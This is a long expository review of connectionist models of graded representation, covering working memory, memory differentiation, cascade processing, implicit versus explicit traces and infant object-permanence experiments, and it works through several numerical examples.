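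Settling can also improve performance. In an earlier paper, *On the Computational Utility of Consciousness*, Mathis and Mozer trained a network to add two-digit numbers in three steps. Settling helped it solve more new problems, whatever the size of the training set, by correcting small errors before they could compound in the next step. They also trained a network on the sequences ABCD and AEFG. Given A, it partly activated both B and E. With settling, it resolved to B and completed ABCD, but without settling, the two sequences blended and the state degenerated.

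To plot such runs, Mathis and Mozer scored how active a target pattern was with e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the target and the current state. This score combines strength and direction, so a reader of the plot could not tell a faint pattern from a contaminated one. For example, weak A scores 0.34 against the target A, and so does a full-strength A with two stray units active at 0.73.

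### All-or-none behaviour from graded units

A unit can become nearly all-or-none by exciting itself. For example, suppose a logistic unit has a connection of weight 8 to itself and a bias of −4. If it starts at 0.55, its next activations are 0.60, 0.69, 0.82 and 0.93, and it settles at 0.98. If it starts at 0.45, it passes through 0.40, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.07 and settles at 0.02. With a weight of 3 and a bias of −1.5, it settles at 0.5 from either starting point. (When the bias is minus half the weight, the unit has two stable values only if the weight is above 4.) The unit's activation is graded throughout, but it would look all-or-none to anyone who saw only the final values.

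O'Reilly, Mozer and colleagues, in *Discrete Representations in Working Memory*, proposed that working memory relies on states of this kind. Working memory is the active maintenance of information during tasks such as understanding a sentence or solving a problem. A discrete representation has a finite set of possible states, like the whole numbers from 1 to 100. If noise turns 42 into 42.3, the system can restore 42, whereas a system that allows every value in between cannot detect the error. However, discrete representations lose fine detail. For example, the self-exciting unit above ends at 0.98 whether it starts at 0.55 or 0.95.

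Their first three simulations used the features *keyboard*, *speakers* and *monitor*. A television has speakers and a monitor, a computer terminal has a keyboard and a monitor, and a synthesizer has a keyboard and speakers. In the first network, all three feature units excited one another. Once the input ended, activation spread to the missing feature, even without noise, and the network's activity no longer showed which object had been presented. The second network had an additional unit for each object, connected to that object's features. It kept the object in memory despite a little noise but lost it when the noise increased. In the third network, which was the most robust, each feature unit excited only itself.

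O'Reilly and colleagues found that they could predict resistance to noise from distinctiveness, meaning how much different representations share units. But the cosine between feature patterns would not reveal that resistance here. Any two of the objects share one of their two features, so their cosine is 0.5 however the feature units are connected. The first network loses these patterns at once and the third can hold them, so an inspector has to examine the connections or run the network.

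In the third design, strong input connections let the network store something quickly, but they also let the next input overwrite it. In a fourth simulation, O'Reilly and colleagues added a gate, modelled on the brain chemical dopamine, that switches the network between updating its memory and maintaining it. The network learned by trial and error to store one item, ignore several others and then recall the first. In such a system, how long a pattern lasts depends on the task as well as on the pattern.

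The behavioural evidence for discrete working memory is suggestive. In one study, people who had to remember a dot's position in a circle placed it too close to the centre of its quadrant, and the error grew after a ten-second delay. In another, people who saw a drawing that could be a duck or a rabbit could usually find only one of the two from memory, although they could still draw the figure. O'Reilly and colleagues read both results as signs of discrete states. However, the remembered positions shifted towards the quadrant centres without all reaching them, so memory also kept some graded information about position. The people who could still draw the figure must also have remembered more about it than the word "duck".

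### Overlap in the hippocampus and the cortex

Cleeremans and Jiménez cite the hypothesis that distinctiveness is the main difference between representations in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and those in the hippocampus, a structure that helps people remember particular events. On this account, a hippocampal unit becomes active only for a specific combination of features. A unit for *red* responds to both a red triangle and a red square, but a unit for *red and triangular* responds only to the red triangle.

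Cer and O'Reilly, in *Neural Mechanisms of Binding in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, divide the work among three regions. The back of the cortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which help it deal with new things that resemble familiar ones. The hippocampus learns quickly and uses sparse patterns, in which few units are active, so a new memory interferes little with old ones. The prefrontal cortex holds information in isolated groups of cells that sustain their own activity.

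Sparse memories, which activate few units, overlap less. Suppose each memory activates 250 of 1,000 units, chosen at random and all equally active. Two memories will share about 62 units on average, so their cosine similarity will be about 0.25. If each memory activates only 20 units, two memories will share an average of 0.4 units, and their cosine similarity will average 0.02. But the sparse memories are also much weaker if strength is measured by the number of active units.

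Cer and O'Reilly describe other drawbacks. Because hippocampal patterns overlap so little, what the hippocampus learns about one thing does not carry over to similar things. It also cannot keep a memory active unless the cue remains. Passing a grocery store may remind someone that there was no milk this morning, but the prefrontal cortex has to maintain that thought once the store is out of sight. In their account, the most distinctive patterns in the brain are therefore not the most stable.

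The division between regions is not absolute. *Inducing representational change in the hippocampus through real-time neurofeedback* reports that two abstract images come to evoke more similar patterns in the hippocampus when one always follows the other.

### When memories move together or apart

Integration is an increase in the overlap between two memories, and differentiation is a decrease. A network trained by back-propagation should tend to integrate two things that predict the same outcome. In 2016, Favila and colleagues instead found differentiation in people who had learned to associate two similar scenes, such as two barns, with the same face. After learning, the two scenes' activity patterns in the hippocampus were less alike than those of unrelated scenes.

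In *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories*, Ritvo, Nguyen and colleagues explained such results with a learning rule that doesn't need to be given correct answers. The change in a connection depends on the product of the activations of the two units it joins. A low product leaves the connection unchanged, a moderate one weakens it and a high one strengthens it.

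In their first simulation, two memories each had six hidden units and shared zero to five of them. Inhibition normally limited activity to about six hidden units. During each trial the model briefly relaxed this limit, so recalling one memory could also activate units belonging to the other. Memories that shared at most one unit did not change, those that shared two moved apart, and those that shared three or more moved together. With all six units equally active, patterns with a cosine of 0.33 moved apart and patterns with a cosine of 0.5 or more moved together.

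Two memories that share two units show how the separation works. While the network recalls the first memory, the four units that belong only to the second become moderately active, and learning weakens their connections to the two shared units. When the network next recalls the second memory, those four units become active without the shared ones. The limit on active units allows two more, so two units further from the first memory join the pattern, which shifts the second memory away from the first and leaves the first unchanged.

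Differentiation happens only if the network learns fast. If the first trial does not weaken the connections enough, the shared units become active again at the next recall and the separation fails. Differentiation in the model is therefore sudden, while integration occurs at any learning rate above zero. Ritvo and colleagues argue that this is why studies find differentiation more often in the hippocampus, which learns faster than the cortex.

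Ritvo and colleagues measured overlap by correlation, which subtracts each pattern's average activation before comparing the two. Patterns A and B have a cosine of 0.67 but a correlation of 0.33. Adding 94 units that are silent in both would leave the cosine unchanged but raise the correlation to 0.66, so a comparison of correlations between two brain regions has to allow for how sparse each region's activity is. Two patterns that share no active units have a cosine of 0 but a negative correlation. When Ritvo and colleagues report that separated memories are "anticorrelated", they mean that the memories overlap less than they would by chance.

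The same simulation reproduces most of the results of an experiment in which people remembered the colours of paired objects, such as two jackets. When the colours were at least 48 degrees apart on a colour wheel, people recalled them accurately. At 24 degrees they remembered the colours as more different than they were, but at 6 degrees they no longer did. The model also predicts that people should remember very similar colours as more alike than they were, which the experiment did not find. Ritvo and colleagues suggest that colours only 6 degrees apart were already too close for people to remember them as much closer.

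The model shows that one simple rule can produce both outcomes, but it is weaker evidence that the brain uses the rule. Ritvo and colleagues chose three experiments that had all reported memories moving apart, set the initial overlap themselves and adjusted the other parameters by hand. They also cite a 2021 study by Molitor and colleagues that found the opposite pattern in part of the hippocampus, where weaker activity in the competing memory went with integration and stronger activity with differentiation.

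Measurement in people adds further difficulties. *Hippocampal mechanisms underlying the resolution of competition in memory and perception* notes that some pairs of scenes may have more distinct patterns than others from the first time people see them. Low similarity after learning therefore shows that learning separated two patterns only if there is also a measurement from before learning or a suitable comparison group. Brain scans also average over many neurons, so the similarity of two scans may differ from the similarity of the underlying firing patterns.

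### Three properties on one axis

Cleeremans and Jiménez draw a graph whose horizontal axis is the overall quality of a representation, from weak and poor-quality to very strong and high-quality. Its curves show how far a representation can influence behaviour, how far the system can control it and how far it is available to experience. Placing a pattern on this axis requires a rule for combining strength, stability and distinctiveness, which they do not supply.

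At one point they describe some representations as "too weak (i.e., not distinctive enough)", which treats strength and distinctiveness as one property. This is partly justified, because weaker patterns are harder to tell apart when noise is constant. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 affects each unit, and an observer assigns every noisy pattern to whichever of A and B is nearer. The observer will be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. If the activation of both patterns falls to a third, the error rate rises to about 24 per cent, although the cosine between them is still 0.67. But strengthening both patterns would not help in a network without noise, and separating them would help even if neither became stronger.

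Strength and stability can also conflict. If A's summed activation halves at every step and weak A's falls by only a tenth, A starts with three times as much but has less after two steps (0.68, against 0.73 for weak A). Added up over all steps, the activation totals 5.4 for A and 9 for weak A. A will therefore have more effect on a module that responds at once, and weak A will have more effect on one that accumulates its input over time.

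Mathis and Mozer tested one such combination directly, with two connected modules. When they held the first module in a meaningful state for 50 steps, the second moved to the corresponding state. It did not do so when they held the first module there for only 30 steps, or when the first module persistently held a blend of two states. These results fit better with a separate minimum for each property than with quality as a weighted sum, where enough of one property could compensate for a lack of another. However, they come from three conditions in one small network.

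In the later version, Cleeremans says a representation must be of high enough quality "in terms of strength, stability in time, or distinctiveness" to become conscious, but he leaves open whether it needs all three. The "or" could mean that one is enough. If all three are necessary, a strong and stable pattern that overlaps heavily with its neighbours would not become conscious.

A defender can reply that the axis describes the usual course of learning, in which attractors become deeper, wider and more distinct together. Ranking two patterns requires no rule for combining the three measures when one pattern is at least as good as the other on all of them. But learning does not always improve all three. In Ritvo and colleagues' model, it strengthens the connections among the units of heavily overlapping memories, which makes the memories overlap even more.

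## How weak and strong traces affect processing

Cleeremans and Jiménez held that every trace influences processing, however poor its quality, but that only a strong trace can produce a response without help from other inputs. Neither of these main claims requires a rule for ranking every pattern. The first comes from a model of how partial results spread through a system.

### Acting on partial results

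Many theories of the 1970s divided a mental task into stages, each of which finished before the next began. To name a picture, a person would identify the object, then find the word, then say it. In *On the Time Relations of Mental Processes* (1979), McClelland proposed the cascade model, in which all the stages run at once and each continuously passes on whatever result it has so far. Munakata and McClelland give a simple form of its equation:

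daᵢ/dt = k(Σⱼ aⱼwᵢⱼ − aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of the receiving unit, aⱼ is the activation of a sending unit, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection between them. The receiving unit's activation moves towards the weighted sum of its inputs and slows as it gets closer. The constant k sets the overall speed.

Suppose three units form a chain with weights of 1, the rate constant k is 0.01 per millisecond, and the first unit receives a steady input of 1. After 100 milliseconds the three activations are 0.63, 0.26 and 0.08. After 500 milliseconds they are 0.99, 0.96 and 0.88. The third unit begins to respond long before the first has finished, whereas in a system of strict stages it would still have received no input.

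In this version of the model, an input a quarter as large produces a quarter of the activation at every moment. If the system responds once the third unit's activation reaches 0.3, the full input produces a response after about 190 milliseconds, and an input of 0.25 never produces one. But the weak input still raises the third unit's activation, so if a second input of 0.25 arrives from another source, the two together bring it to 0.3 after about 310 milliseconds.

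It can be hard to tell a cascade from a series of stages by timing people's responses. Psychologists often looked for stages by checking whether two changes to a task, such as blurring a picture and choosing one with a rarer name, together slowed people by the sum of their separate delays. If so, they assigned the changes to different stages. McClelland found that changes to the speeds of two different processes should also have additive effects in a cascade, while two changes to the speed of the same process should tend to interact. Additive reaction times therefore do not show that one stage waits for another to finish.

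Most later models apply the equation to a unit's net input and then pass the result through the logistic function or a similar curve. Researchers who study learning often skip the gradual build-up and calculate the final value in one step. This loses some of the dynamics, but it makes traces of different strengths easy to compare.

### What a weak trace needs

A logistic output unit with a bias of −4 stays almost off unless something excites it. Such a unit might stand for a word that someone is trying to recall. A weak trace of the word adds 1.5 to the unit's net input, and a helpful context, such as a sentence that the word would complete, adds 2.5. With neither, the unit's activation is 0.02. The trace alone raises it to 0.08 and the context alone to 0.18, but the two together raise it to 0.50.

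The trace raises the activation by 0.06 without the context and by 0.32 with it, although it adds 1.5 to the unit's input each time, because the logistic curve is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in the middle. The trace also has little effect when the context is very strong. If the context added 7, the activation would be 0.95 without the trace and 0.99 with it. A weak trace therefore matters most, and is easiest for an experimenter to detect, in a context where the other inputs put the unit's activation near the middle of its range.

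Cleeremans and Jiménez write that traces influence processing regardless of their strength, but also that weak traces cannot influence behaviour on their own. These claims seem to conflict, but they can both be true of this unit if a response requires an activation of 0.5, because the trace alone raises the activation without producing a response. If the activation is instead the probability of a response, the trace alone makes the response about four times as likely, which an experimenter would notice with enough trials. Whether weak traces affect behaviour only in combination therefore depends on how a system turns activation into behaviour.

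If the unit's bias is −4, a strong trace that adds 7 to its input raises its activation to 0.95, even if the context adds nothing. Cleeremans and Jiménez use the term "generative capacity" for this power to determine a response. The trace still needs its own stimulus, such as a question that the word answers, but it doesn't need other inputs that favour the same response. The strength required also depends on the unit's bias. With a bias of −10, the same trace would raise the activation only to 0.05.

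### Implicit, explicit and automatic

Cleeremans and Jiménez divide their axis of quality into three regions. Implicit representations, on the left, affect responses in combination with other inputs but are too weak for the system to control. Explicit representations, in the middle, have generative capacity, and the system can still inhibit them. Automatic representations, on the right, are too strong for the system to inhibit. They regard the change from one region to the next as continuous.

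The output unit can illustrate all three. Suppose the system can send it an inhibiting signal of −5, for instance when the word would be rude. The trace that adds 7 is explicit by this test, since the signal cuts the activation from 0.95 to 0.12. A trace that adds 12 is automatic, because the activation is still 0.95 with the signal. A signal of −12 would cut even this one to 0.02, so whether a trace is automatic depends on how much inhibition the system can produce.

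Two of the curves on Cleeremans and Jiménez's graph describe these changes. Potency, the power to influence behaviour, rises with quality. Control is low for weak representations, highest for fairly strong ones and low again for very strong ones. A third curve, for conscious experience, combines the other two. Cleeremans and Jiménez write that they "simply assume" the shapes of the first two curves, which are not based on data.

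The output unit at least shows that a simple mechanism can produce curves like these. In the table, the activation a trace produces alone measures its potency, and the amount by which the signal of −5 reduces that activation measures control.

| Trace adds | Activation alone | With the inhibiting signal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
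| 9 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

As a trace gets stronger, potency rises along an S-shaped curve, while control rises and then falls. Control is low at the top of the table only because a weak trace produces little activation to remove. The signal removes 99 per cent of the activation in the first row, 87 per cent in the row for 7 and 5 per cent in the last, so the weakest trace is proportionally the easiest to control.

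Cleeremans and Jiménez give a different reason why weak representations escape control. They argue that a system cannot control what it cannot tell apart from other things. The output unit example leaves this out because it supplies a signal aimed at the right unit. A real system would first have to detect that the trace was affecting its response.

Destrebecqz and Cleeremans had people press a key to show where a stimulus had appeared on a screen, without telling them that the positions followed a repeating sequence. For one group, the next stimulus came 250 milliseconds after each response. For the other, it came immediately, which was meant to leave too little time for strong traces of the sequence to form. Afterwards, both groups could generate parts of the sequence when asked to, but the group without the pause kept producing them when asked to avoid them. Only the group with the pause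 could recognise fragments of the sequence better than chance.

Cleeremans and Jiménez conclude that the group without the pause had traces strong enough to guide the next key press, given the one before, but too weak for people to notice and suppress. A weak trace would have been easy to suppress in the output unit, so the result fits their view that the difficulty lies in detecting it. They also chose the shorter interval because they expected this effect. However, nobody measured the strength of the traces, and the evidence that they were weak is the behaviour that their weakness is supposed to explain.

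Classical theories have trouble accounting for the implicit region, as Cleeremans argued in *Principles for Implicit Learning* (1997). Charles Ling and Marin Marinov wrote a program that learned sequences as a decision tree, which is easy to turn into if-then rules. The program has to read its stored knowledge to use it, so a programmer could add a procedure that reports that knowledge. It is hard to see how such a rule could affect behaviour yet remain inaccessible. But this argument applies only to knowledge stored as rules. Dennett's chess program behaved as if it wanted to get its queen out early, but it had no rule to that effect that it could report.

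Cleeremans also argues that control should be greatest in the middle of the axis, where representations are strong enough to determine a response but may still be wrong. On this account, weak representations can do little harm, and very strong ones have usually had enough training to be well adapted. Both assumptions are questionable. A misleading weak trace can strongly affect a unit whose other inputs are not decisive, as the trace in the example did when it raised the activation from 0.18 to 0.50. Training on unrepresentative examples can also produce a strong trace that is wrong. Cleeremans accepts that there are exceptions, such as addiction and the Stroop task, in which the habit of reading interferes when people try to name the ink colour of a word like "red".

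### How learning strengthens a trace

In this framework, a trace moves to the right along the axis as learning changes the weights. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, followed this process in a network that learned to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar. The grammar is a diagram of points joined by lettered arrows, and any path from the start to the end spells a string, such as TXS or TSXXTVPS. Each letter appears on two arrows, so the network needs more than the current letter to predict the next one. For example, S or X can come after TX, but T or V comes after TXX.

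They used a simple recurrent network, a design introduced by Jeffrey Elman. After each letter, the network copies the activations of its hidden units onto a set of context units, which feed into the hidden units along with the next letter. The hidden pattern can therefore carry an active trace of earlier letters, and the weights determine what effect that trace has.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on all 43 strings of three to eight letters. Before training and after every 50 passes through the strings, up to 1,000, they compared its predictions with the true probabilities of the next letter given the last one to six letters, including the current one. After 50 and 100 passes, the predictions best matched the probabilities based on the current letter alone. Later they best matched those based on two letters, then three, four and five. The match with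 the six-letter probabilities was still improving at the end of training. Because the sets of probabilities overlap a good deal, the results show a gradual shift towards longer sequences, not separate steps.

Munakata and McClelland add an earlier step, in which the network learns how common each letter is. According to the original paper, however, the network's outputs match the letter frequencies before it has learned anything, because an untrained network activates all its output units about equally and the letters are about equally common.

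The network learns short-range structure first because it has to build on its own hidden patterns. Early in training, the weights from the letters keep changing, so the context units receive a different pattern for the same letter from one pass to the next, and the adjustments to their weights cancel out. After 100 passes, the network responded almost identically to the first and second S in a string. Once each letter produces a stable pattern, the network can use it to tell which letter came before, and the new patterns then carry information about letters further back. By the end of training, an extra S five letters earlier could change a similar network's prediction. It had learned that P or V can follow TSSXXV but only V can follow TSSSXXV, because the longer string had to finish within eight letters.

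Servan-Schreiber and colleagues point out that even an untrained recurrent network produces different hidden patterns after different letters. Training gives these traces of earlier letters a consistent effect on the output.

That effect need not grow at a steady rate. Munakata and McClelland describe a network that learned to predict which side of a balance scale would go down, given the weights on each side and their distances from the centre. Its knowledge of weight changed little at first, then improved rapidly and levelled off, much as children seem to move from one stage to the next. This happened because the signal passes through two layers of connections. If both connection weights along a path are 0.1, their combined effect is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and increasing one by 0.1 adds only 0.01. If both are 1, the same increase adds 0.1. The network learned about distance later because distance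 varied less often in the training examples.

They also note that the model may not reproduce every feature of children's transitions, and suggest that adding random noise to each unit's input would help. Noise has the largest effect when a unit is near the middle of its range. If a logistic unit's net input is 0, changing it by 1 in either direction moves the activation to 0.27 or 0.73. If the net input is 4, the same change moves the activation to 0.95 or 0.99. A child or a network in the middle of a transition should therefore respond less consistently than one that has just begun to learn or has finished.

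Training can also weaken a trace. In a harder version of the letter task, each string began and ended with the same letter, T or P, with other letters in between. At first, the letters in between had the same probabilities whichever letter began the string. After 900,000 strings, a network with 15 hidden units clearly predicted the right last letter 75 per cent of the time, clearly predicted the wrong one 6 per cent of the time, and made no clear prediction in the remaining cases. Since the right predictions for the middle letters were the same after T and P, back-propagation tended to make the hidden patterns the same too, which weakened the trace of the first letter.

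Servan-Schreiber and colleagues then changed the training strings so that one continuation in the middle was more common after T and another after P. The network now got the last letter right every time, even on test strings without this difference. It kept a trace of the first letter because that letter was slightly useful for predicting the middle ones.

The trace of the first letter changed the hidden patterns only slightly, but it determined the prediction at the end of the string. Patterns at the same point in strings beginning with T and P were more alike than patterns at different points in strings beginning with the same letter. Large weights can give such a small difference a large effect. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0.55 after T and 0.45 after P, and feeds an output unit with a bias of −20 through a weight of 40. The output unit's activation will be 0.88 in the first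 case and 0.12 in the second. Anyone who judged the trace by its size in the hidden layer would have seriously underestimated its effect on the output.

The strongest traces are hard to unlearn as well as to inhibit. When back-propagation reduces the squared error of a logistic unit, the size of each correction depends on the slope of the logistic curve, which is close to zero when the unit is almost fully on. If the unit in the earlier example should be off, the correction for the trace that adds 12 is about 370 times smaller than the correction for a trace that raises the unit's activation only to 0.5. Munakata and McClelland call this resistance entrenchment, and suggest that it may explain why networks retain words from early in training better than words introduced later.

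### Competition between active and latent traces

The inhibiting signal in the earlier example can come from an active trace, a pattern that the system maintains, such as a new instruction or a current goal. This trace often has to work against a latent trace, a change in the weights left by past behaviour. The latent trace has no activation of its own, so it takes effect only when a stimulus sends activation through the changed weights. The resulting activation then competes with the active trace for control of the response.

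Munakata and McClelland use this competition to explain perseveration, in which people repeat an earlier response when it is no longer appropriate, as when infants search for a toy in its old hiding place. In the models they describe, latent traces build up through Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connections between units that are active together. Hebbian learning strengthens whatever response the network makes, correct or not.

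A small example shows how the balance between latent and active traces can change. Suppose each reach to the left adds 0.5 to the future input of a *left* unit, so that after four reaches the latent trace contributes 2. The toy then moves to the right, and an active trace of its new position gives the *right* unit an input of 3, which falls by a tenth at each step. After three steps this input is 2.19 and the system would still reach to the right, but after four it is 1.97 and the system would reach to the left. With only one earlier reach to the left, the active trace would have remained stronger for 17 steps. With six, the two inputs would have been equal at the start.

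Each mistake makes the next one more likely. If the system reaches left after four steps, the latent trace grows to 2.5. The next time the toy appears on the right, an active trace that starts at 3 will be stronger than the latent trace for only one step.

The system can fail either because its habit is strong or because it loses the new information too quickly. These failures look the same from outside, and shortening the delay would help in either case. An experimenter could separate the two causes by varying the number of earlier reaches and the length of the delay independently, then working out how fast the active trace fades.

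Cleeremans and Jiménez adopt a related distinction from O'Reilly and Munakata, between processing that relies on maintained activation and processing that relies on weight changes. Maintained activation is faster and more flexible because the system can replace one instruction with another without undoing what it has learned, but the system must keep the pattern active. O'Reilly and Munakata suggest that the frontal cortex uses its maintained patterns to bias processing elsewhere in the brain. Cleeremans and Jiménez do not claim to have explained how it acquires a useful set of patterns, but they suggest that slow weight changes come first and gradually produce representations strong enough for the system to maintain.

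Whether a habit counts as automatic can therefore change from moment to moment. The trace that added 7 to the output unit was explicit because a signal of −5 cut the activation to 0.12. If that signal comes from an active trace that has faded to half its strength, the activation rises to 0.62, and the system can no longer reliably suppress the habit even though the habit is no stronger than before.

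## Why knowledge shows in one test and not in another

If a weak trace can affect one response without producing another, two tests of the same knowledge may give opposite results. Developmental psychologists have long argued about such a case in babies. When babies of three and a half months see a screen apparently swing through the space where a box stands hidden, they look longer than at a similar but physically possible event. Renée Baillargeon and many others concluded that babies this young understand that hidden objects continue to exist, which psychologists call object permanence. Yet babies don't retrieve a completely hidden toy until about eight months, although they start reaching for visible things at three or four months.

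Researchers who credit young babies with a principle of object permanence usually explain their failure to reach for a hidden toy by something else, such as poor coordination or memory. In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) proposed that the knowledge itself is graded. They argued that a baby's representation of a hidden toy grows stronger over several months, and that looking requires a weaker representation than reaching. They compared babies to planets, which move in accordance with Kepler's laws without having any knowledge of them. Babies who look longer at an impossible event may likewise behave as the principle requires without having stored it.

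### Teaching the action first

To get a toy from under a cloth, a baby has to act on one object to reach another. Adele Diamond suggested that babies cannot organise such a sequence until they are about seven and a half months old. Five-month-olds can get a toy from under a transparent cover but not an opaque one, which was already some evidence against her suggestion. But a baby who grabs at a visible toy may knock the cover off by accident.

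Munakata and colleagues therefore chose a task in which grabbing at the toy did not help. In their first experiment, seven-month-olds sat at a table with a toy out of reach on the far end of a towel. They practised until they had pulled the towel and got the toy within 20 seconds twice in a row, which took about nine minutes on average. The experimenter then placed either a transparent or an opaque screen between the baby and the toy. Half of the trials had no toy, to measure how often babies pulled the towel for its own sake. Twelve babies each had seven trials of each of the four combinations of screen and toy or no toy, 28 in all.

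With the transparent screen, the toy's presence added an average of 2.75 retrievals out of seven. With the opaque screen it added only 0.67, although the babies had learned the action, which was the same for both screens. The difference was statistically significant on a one-tailed test (p = .03), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but a two-tailed test would have given about .06. The results exclude another twelve babies, ten who failed the training and two who became upset.

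The babies may have taken the opaque screen for a solid wall, or needed to see the toy moving to keep pulling. A second experiment addressed both possibilities by using a button that made a ledge drop, so that the toy slid under the screen to the baby at once. Practice with visible toys may also have taught the babies to act only when they could see one. In a third experiment, babies therefore learned to use the button without any toy, with equal exposure to both screens, and then watched four demonstrations with a toy. The table gives the average number of retrievals, or of button presses, out of seven.

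| Experiment | Transparent screen, toy | Transparent screen, no toy | Opaque screen, toy | Opaque screen, no toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 5.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Button | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Button, trained without toys | 4.7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The third experiment gave the clearest result (p < .003). It also counts against the idea that babies lose interest in toys they cannot see. With the opaque screen, they pressed the button about 3.5 times whether or not there was a toy, more often than when they could see that the ledge was empty. They seem to have been willing to press but insensitive to whether a toy was there.

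Across the three experiments, 36 babies finished and 33 did not, 28 of those 33 because they failed the training. The findings therefore apply to babies who learn such actions quickly. But a lack of skill is a less plausible explanation for their results than it would be for slower learners.

### A toy that arrives by itself

Elizabeth Spelke, one of the best-known defenders of the view that young babies represent hidden objects, agreed in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge* (1998) that limits on action cannot be the whole explanation. If they were, babies of all ages should search equally well once the task required only a simple, direct reach.

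In a test of this kind, Spelke and von Hofsten (2001, *Predictive Reaching for Occluded Objects by 6-Month-Old Infants*) showed 63 babies a toy that moved down a board and into reach. For some babies, a box hid the toy for 0.5 or 0.9 seconds just before it arrived. The box was above the area where babies reach, so it did not block their hands, but the babies had to start reaching before the toy reappeared.

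Babies had a hand near the toy in time on 34 to 39 per cent of trials without the box, depending on the toy's path, but on only 2 to 5 per cent with it. When the toy passed below the box and stayed visible, all the groups reached for it on at least half of the trials, so they did not see the box as a barrier. They were also still paying attention, because they followed the toy most consistently when the larger box was there. Although they rarely had a hand near the toy in time when the box hid it, they kept turning their heads while it was out of sight, and over repeated trials they began to anticipate where it would reappear.

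Spelke and von Hofsten concluded that babies represent hidden objects less precisely than visible ones, and that their precision improves with age. A baby can register that something is behind a screen without representing much about it, but reaching for it takes more precision because the hand has to go to a particular place at a particular time. Precision also seems to limit what looking tests reveal. Babies of four and a half months look longer when a screen swings all the way through the space that a hidden object occupies, but not when it swings through 80 per cent of that space. At six and a half months they look longer at 80 per cent, but not at 50.

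Precision in this sense is closer to distinctiveness than to strength, because an imprecise representation of one location overlaps with those of nearby locations. But in a noisy system, weaker patterns are also harder to tell apart, so the two proposals often predict the same behaviour.

### A network that keeps track of a ball

Munakata and colleagues built a simple recurrent network, like the one that learned letter strings, to show how experience could strengthen such representations. It had 14 input units, covering seven positions at two depths, and 15 hidden units. At each step it had to predict the next input. In some events a ball sat in one place while a barrier moved in front of it, stayed for a varying time and moved away. Other events had only a barrier, only a ball, or nothing. While the barrier covered the ball's position, the input was the same whether or not a ball was there,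 so the network could predict the ball's reappearance only if its hidden units kept an active trace of it.

Munakata and colleagues measured the network's sensitivity to the covered ball from its prediction for the moment when the ball should reappear. They took the predicted activation of the ball unit and subtracted its value in the same event without a ball. This difference grew gradually over 1,000 passes through the training events. At any stage of training, it was smaller the longer the ball had been hidden.

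They also measured the trace directly. To isolate the hidden units' response to a ball behind the barrier, they subtracted the pattern for the barrier alone from the pattern for the barrier with the ball behind it. They likewise subtracted the pattern for an empty scene from the pattern for a visible ball. They then took the dot product of the two results, multiplying them unit by unit and adding the products. This score rose with training and fell with each step the ball stayed hidden. It does not depend on the network's predictions, but it mixes the trace's strength with its direction, because it rises when the trace grows or when its direction becomes more like that of a visible ball.

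In a further simulation, each of 35 objects was a pattern of three active units out of seven. After training on 30 of them, the network kept track of the other five almost as well, because their patterns overlapped with the familiar ones. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that networks like these would not generalise to other changes, such as a barrier that came from the other side. Munakata and colleagues agreed, but replied that babies have much more varied experience than the network had.

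### Why looking succeeds first

Munakata and colleagues then gave the network a second output layer to represent reaching. It received input from the same hidden units and had the same task as the first, but it started learning later and learned at a tenth of the rate. For part of the training, the network showed the same pattern as seven-month-olds: the original output distinguished a covered ball from no ball, while the reaching output did this only for a visible ball.

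A smaller example shows how one representation can have both effects. Suppose an internal unit has an activation of 0.9 for a visible ball, 0.4 for a covered ball and 0 for no ball. It feeds two logistic output units, one for looking and one for reaching, each with a bias of −4. The connection to the looking unit has a weight of 11, and the connection to the reaching unit has a weight of 6.

| Ball | Internal unit | Looking unit | Reaching unit |
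|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Covered | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Covered, after more learning | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| None | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If a response requires an activation of 0.5, the system at first responds to the covered ball by looking but not by reaching. Once the internal unit's activation for the covered ball rises to 0.8, the system also reaches, even though the weight to the reaching unit has not changed.

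The full network behaved similarly. Munakata and colleagues froze the reaching output's weights when it had just begun to respond to covered balls, and let the rest of the network keep learning. Reaching improved about as much as in a normal network. When they instead froze the weights that formed the representation, reaching still improved but remained much worse after longer delays.

The simulation does not explain why reaching should need a stronger representation. The reaching output made the same sort of prediction as the other output and lagged because the designers slowed it down. Munakata and colleagues suggest that reaching may take more effort, or that babies have had less practice at it.

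They also acknowledge that looking and reaching may depend on separate representations. The brain has partly separate visual pathways for recognising things and for acting on them, and Spelke and von Hofsten once proposed that babies fail to coordinate the two. They later rejected this explanation because babies can reach for objects in the dark and track them behind a screen, which should both require coordination. But coordination may take time, which an experimenter could test by slowing the toy down. An explanation based on separate systems must also account for why babies improve with age on a single task. Munakata and colleagues argue that this improvement probably requires representations to strengthen within each pathway.

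Some psychologists doubt that the looking tests reveal any knowledge of hidden objects. Marshall Haith suggested that a lingering sensory impression of the object could explain the longer looking. Spelke replied that in adults such impressions fade at least ten times too quickly to explain the result, and that babies also respond to objects that have been out of sight for much longer.

Spelke also cites evidence that some animals can represent hidden objects without any experience of them. Newborn chicks that had seen only a fully visible triangle recognised it when something covered its centre. The graded account is compatible with this evidence, since a network could start with connections that already support a weak representation.

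### Faces that patients cannot recognise

Some adults with brain damage show a similar gap. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise familiar faces, but some learn to pair a face with its correct name faster than with a wrong one. Psychologists call this covert recognition. One explanation is that the brain still recognises the face normally but the result does not reach consciousness.

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993) proposed in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property* that recognition itself is damaged but still partly works. To test this, they damaged the visual part of a simple face-recognition network. The network became worse at naming faces but still showed covert recognition in three kinds of task, including relearning names.

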